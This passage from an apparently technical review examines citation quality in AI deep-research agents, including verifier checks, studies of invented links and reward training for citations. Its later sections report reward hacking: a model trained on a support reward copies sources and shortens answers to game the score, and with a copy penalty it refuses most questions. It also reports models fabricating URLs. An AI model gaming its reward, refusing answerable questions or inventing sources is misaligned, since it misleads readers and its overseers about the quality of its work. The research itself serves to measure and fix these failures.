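The extracts cut the share of failed citations from 12.4 to 5.9 per cent. RACE scores barely changed, so neither repair seems to have made the reports less thorough or readable.

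The gains in recall are less certain. Recall was 5.2 points higher in the runs with extracts than in the original runs. If the two sets of runs were independent samples, the standard error of that difference would be √(3.9² + 4.1²), or about 5.7 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16. On the same assumption, the instruction's gain of 5.1 points would have a standard error of 5.0.

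But every version answered the same 50 tasks, and a task that is hard for one version is probably hard for the others. If *a* and *b* are the two standard errors and *r* is the correlation between the versions' scores on each task, the standard error of the difference is

√(*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*)

For the recall gains to pass the usual 95 per cent test, the correlation *r* would have to be about 0.78 for the extracts and 0.75 for the instruction. Correlations that high are possible but would be surprising in a system that searches afresh each time. The precision gain from the extracts needs a correlation of only about 0.17, so it is probably real, while the recall gains are promising but not established. The similar size of the two recall gains adds little evidence, because both are measured against the same runs of the original system, and unusually poor runs would inflate both.

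The instruction adds almost no overhead and, as intended, reduced citation faults from 70 to 60 per cent of the supervisor's errors. Using extracts may not suit every system. In the RAGTIME tests, GPT Researcher's reports were slightly less well supported when it wrote from snippets instead of notes. AI-Q's notes were unusually poor and already came with passages from the cited pages, so the repair may have worked mainly by removing wording that the supervisor would otherwise have copied.

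Even with either repair, about 30 per cent of the sentences that needed a citation still had none that supported them.

### Before, during or after writing

A system can choose its evidence before it writes a sentence, cite while it writes, or add citations to a finished text. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) introduced a method of the first kind, in which a model chooses short passages for each sentence before writing it. This cut the time people needed to check the text by almost half, because they had much less to read for each citation, but it had little effect on citation accuracy. WebWeaver's store of numbered evidence applies the same idea more loosely, fixing the sources for each section but not for each sentence.

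*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the other two approaches, mostly with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The fairest comparison is between the versions that used ordinary retrieval, because the more elaborate methods differ in many ways besides when they add citations. In the table, the citation score combines precision and recall, measured against the citations in each test's answer key. Coverage is meant to be the share of the key's citations that appear in the answer.

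| Test | Citation score, citing while writing | Citation score, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 31.9 | 34.0 | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7 | 9.3 | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2 | 27.2 | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 76.9 | 67.1 | 70.2% | 75.4% |

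Adding citations after writing gave higher coverage than citing while writing on all four tests, but a lower citation score on three. It took about as long on two tests, and 1.4 and 2.5 times as long on the other two.

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written for high-stakes work. Their human reviewers found citations that were invented or outside the answer key in 37 per cent of answers cited this way, compared with 41 per cent when the model cited as it wrote. The difference is small, and some of the automatic results are puzzling. One method scored 88 per cent on recall and 27 per cent on coverage, although the two measures have almost identical definitions. On ALCE, citing afterwards scored 88.1 without retrieval and 34.0 with it, although retrieval nearly always helped elsewhere. On FEVER, for example, retrieval raised the score for citing while writing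 from 27 to 77, a far larger effect than any change in when the model cited.

How a system adds citations after writing also affects how well a report is grounded. In the basic method, which *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) uses as a baseline, a model writes an answer and a program then looks for the sentences in the documents that best match it. A sentence can match the answer closely without supporting it. For example, the claim that Port Ellery cut its waiting times by a fifth would closely match the transport office's review, but the review covers only two routes.

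*GenerationPrograms* (2025) has a model reconstruct, step by step, how the sources could have produced the finished text. This method scored 47.4 out of 100 for matching citations to sentences, compared with 7.8 for asking a model to find the sources. Anthropic's citation agent also works after the research is finished, so its accuracy probably depends heavily on how it searches for each claim's source.

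An agent that adds citations can also check existing ones. *Nomad* (2026) gives a model the drafted sections and citation records, and instructs it to remove or replace citations that don't support their claims and to add missing ones. If the model finds no suitable source, it leaves the claim uncited. This should raise precision, but recall rises only when the model finds a better source. In the Port Ellery report, the model would keep the false sentence but remove its citation. Readers would then see that the sentence had no source, but correcting it to "on two routes" would be much better.

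### Checks during the research

Checking a searcher's answer can catch a mistake before other agents build on it. In *PANINI-DR* (2026), a program first checks that the answer is of the right type, such as a date or a name, and comes with evidence. A verifier agent then decides whether the evidence both supports the answer and rules out plausible alternatives. For example, a searcher might answer "Ronald Reagan" to the sub-question of who was president when a document was signed. The verifier should reject that answer if the signing date falls outside his time in office. When the verifier rejects an answer, it tells the searcher what is missing, and the searcher can try again a limited number of times.

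*VeriTrace* checks the sources as well as the answers. A model scores each page for relevance and credibility, and if a page is relevant but not credible, the planner looks for a more authoritative source. When a new finding contradicts an old one, the system records the conflict and keeps both. It also stores exact quotations with their addresses, and no model rewrites the quotations before the writing stage. When both systems used the same Qwen model, *VeriTrace* beat its strongest rival by 1.8 points on RACE, but RACE doesn't measure citation quality.

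The benefit of such a check depends on the verifier's accuracy. Suppose 30 of a searcher's 100 claims are unsupported, and the verifier accepts 80 per cent of supported claims and 20 per cent of unsupported ones. It would pass 56 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones, so the unsupported share would fall from 30 to about 10 per cent. It would also send back 14 supported claims, each of which would need another round of work.

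Retries can undo part of this gain. If the searcher only rewords an unsupported claim, and each version has an independent 20 per cent chance of passing a check, the chance that one passes within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. The searcher should therefore have to find new evidence before it retries, or drop the claim.

Checking the notes also can't prevent mistakes the writer makes later. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) uses a verifier at the planning, research and writing stages. At the research stage, a program also requires every cited address to match a page the system retrieved. This rule doesn't rely on a model's judgement and should stop almost all invented links, unless the writing stage adds new ones.

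### Dead and invented links

Many systems don't seem to enforce such a rule. In April 2026, Rao and colleagues reported on 53,090 links from reports on DeepResearch Bench tasks and 168,021 from answers to experts' questions in 32 fields. The 53,090 links probably include some from models they later excluded, since the ten models they analysed account for only 23,269. The 168,021 links come from data returned by the companies' search tools, so they may include pages the answers never cited.

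To tell dead links from invented ones, a program requests each address. If the page doesn't open, the program looks it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A saved copy shows that the page once existed, so the link is dead. If the archive has no copy, the program counts the link as invented. Pages that block automated requests don't count as failures, because nearly all of them belong to working sites, many with paywalls or bot blockers.

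| Model | Links checked | Didn't open | Counted as invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Rao and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds. That may be true of the links that didn't open, but some of the links counted as invented probably worked once, because the archive doesn't hold every page.

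They also conclude that research agents invent links more often than ordinary models with search, at 10.7 per cent compared with 4.8. The higher figure comes mostly from Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent was below the average for ordinary models, so the result reflects Google's product more than research agents in general. Every failed link from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 counted as invented, which suggests that these models sometimes wrote addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results.

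Rao and colleagues then let three models call a link checker, an 83-line program, while answering 435 questions. The share of links that didn't open fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models needed an average of 1.6 to 4.1 rounds of correction.

The improvement is large, but the headline figure of fewer than 1 per cent of links still failing is too low. A more detailed breakdown for GPT-5.1 lists 0.6 per cent of links as dead and 1.8 per cent as probably invented, or 2.4 per cent in total. The checker also couldn't classify 10 to 20 per cent of the models' links. When the researchers used a real browser to open a sample of unclassified links from an earlier run, 11 per cent were dead. If that rate holds here, another 1 to 2 per cent of all links don't work.

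A model must also act on the checker's results. The small model GPT-5 nano often proposed the same bad links again. After up to 14 rounds, 7.5 per cent of its links still didn't work, and 48 of them were invented.

A link checker can't determine whether a page supports a claim. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a report that said the British competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The citation would pass a link checker because the link opened the authority's own page on the case, but that page gave the closing date as 3 November. In another report, the price of a company takeover was correct, but a link checker would flag the citation because the link had never existed.

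Even a perfect link checker would not fix most of the failures in the PwC tests, because nearly all the links already worked. It could also cause new failures, because a model can pass the check by replacing a dead link with any page that opens.

### Training models to cite

Developers can also train the model itself to cite better. They usually start by training it to imitate a stronger model's reports, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several reports on each question and a scoring program rates them. Training then makes the model more likely to write reports like the higher-rated ones.

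*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way. Half of the reward was based on criteria for the report's content, such as facts it should include. Format and citation quality each counted for 20 per cent, and sufficient use of search for 10 per cent. *DR Tulu* (2025) started from the same Qwen model and was trained with similar rewards. The table compares the two models on questions about scientific literature.

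| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall | Training at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 53.7% | 40.3% | None |
| *DEEPRUBRIC*, after imitation | 83.9% | 61.4% | 3 GPU-hours |
| *DEEPRUBRIC*, after reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 72.2% | 750 GPU-hours |
| *DR Tulu*, after imitation | 65.3% | 51.6% | 136 GPU-hours |
| *DR Tulu*, after reinforcement learning | 88.6% | 73.7% | 9,700 GPU-hours |
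| OpenAI's research agent | 77.4% | 43.1% | Not given |
| Ai2's ScholarQA, using Claude Sonnet | 92.4% | 81.2% | Not given |

Training made a small model better at citing than OpenAI's agent on these questions. Zhu and colleagues put their total cost at about $1,700, compared with at least $30,000 for *DR Tulu*. Most of their gain came from the cheapest stage, in which the model learned to imitate reports on 200 questions. That stage accounted for 30 of the 38 points gained in precision and 21 of the 32 in recall. The rewards for content, format and searching changed at the same time as the reward for citations, so the later gains can't be credited to the citation reward alone.

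ScholarQA, a fixed procedure built on a general commercial model, did even better, so a system can produce good citations without a model trained specially for cited reports.

Rewarding citations can also encourage models to game the score. The *DR Tulu* paper warns that a model can raise its citation precision by copying sources word for word, and DR Tulu's scoring criteria change during training to penalise such tricks. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) limits each paragraph to 12 citations and scores citation precision as zero if any citation is invented.

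Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured what happens when the reward is simply the share of sentences that the sources support. Let *c* be the share of sentences copied from the sources, *s*꜀ the share of copied sentences with support, and *s*ₐ the share of the model's own sentences with support. The reward is then

*R* = *s*ₐ + *c*(*s*꜀ − *s*ₐ)

In one set of answers labelled by people, 98.1 per cent of copied sentences were supported, compared with 87.8 per cent of sentences the models wrote themselves. A model with those rates could raise its score from 87.8 to 98.1 per cent by switching from writing every sentence itself to copying every sentence, without becoming more reliable when it writes its own.

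The table shows what a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to do when it answered questions from passages it was given.

| Training | Sentences supported | Text copied | Average length | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0% |
| Reward for support, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% |
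| Reward for support, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% |

With the plain reward, the model's answers had nearly perfect support but were only 14 words long, and they contained the correct short answer in 28 per cent of cases instead of 45. The penalty for copying led the model to refuse most questions.

Pham and colleagues fixed this by scoring each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the model mostly wrote it itself, it says more than the question already does, and the passages support it. "Port Ellery has buses" would earn nothing in reply to a question about Port Ellery's buses. If a checking model gives a sentence that passes the first two tests a probability *p* of having support, its credit is

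max(0, 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5)

This value is 0 for any probability up to 0.5, about 0.26 at 0.6 and 0.85 at 0.9, so clear support counts for more than borderline support. Training then compares each sentence with all the others written for the same question, so a copied or empty sentence can't benefit from being in a good answer.

Across five sets of questions, the share of the Qwen model's own sentences that lacked support fell from 4.7 to 2.9 per cent, while the number of supported ones rose from 2.2 to 3.0 per answer. For a Llama model trained in the same way, human annotators found that the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2 to 24.8 per cent. As a side effect of the new reward, the models refused to answer less often, even when the passages didn't contain the answer.

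These were short answers from models with up to 9 billion parameters, and the models didn't have to search. A research agent rewarded mostly for content, as in *DEEPRUBRIC*, would gain little by writing 14-word reports. It could still learn to favor easily supported claims, such as a single figure from one page, over comparisons that a reader would find more useful. That would raise both citation precision and recall, so researchers would also have to track what kinds of claims the reports make.
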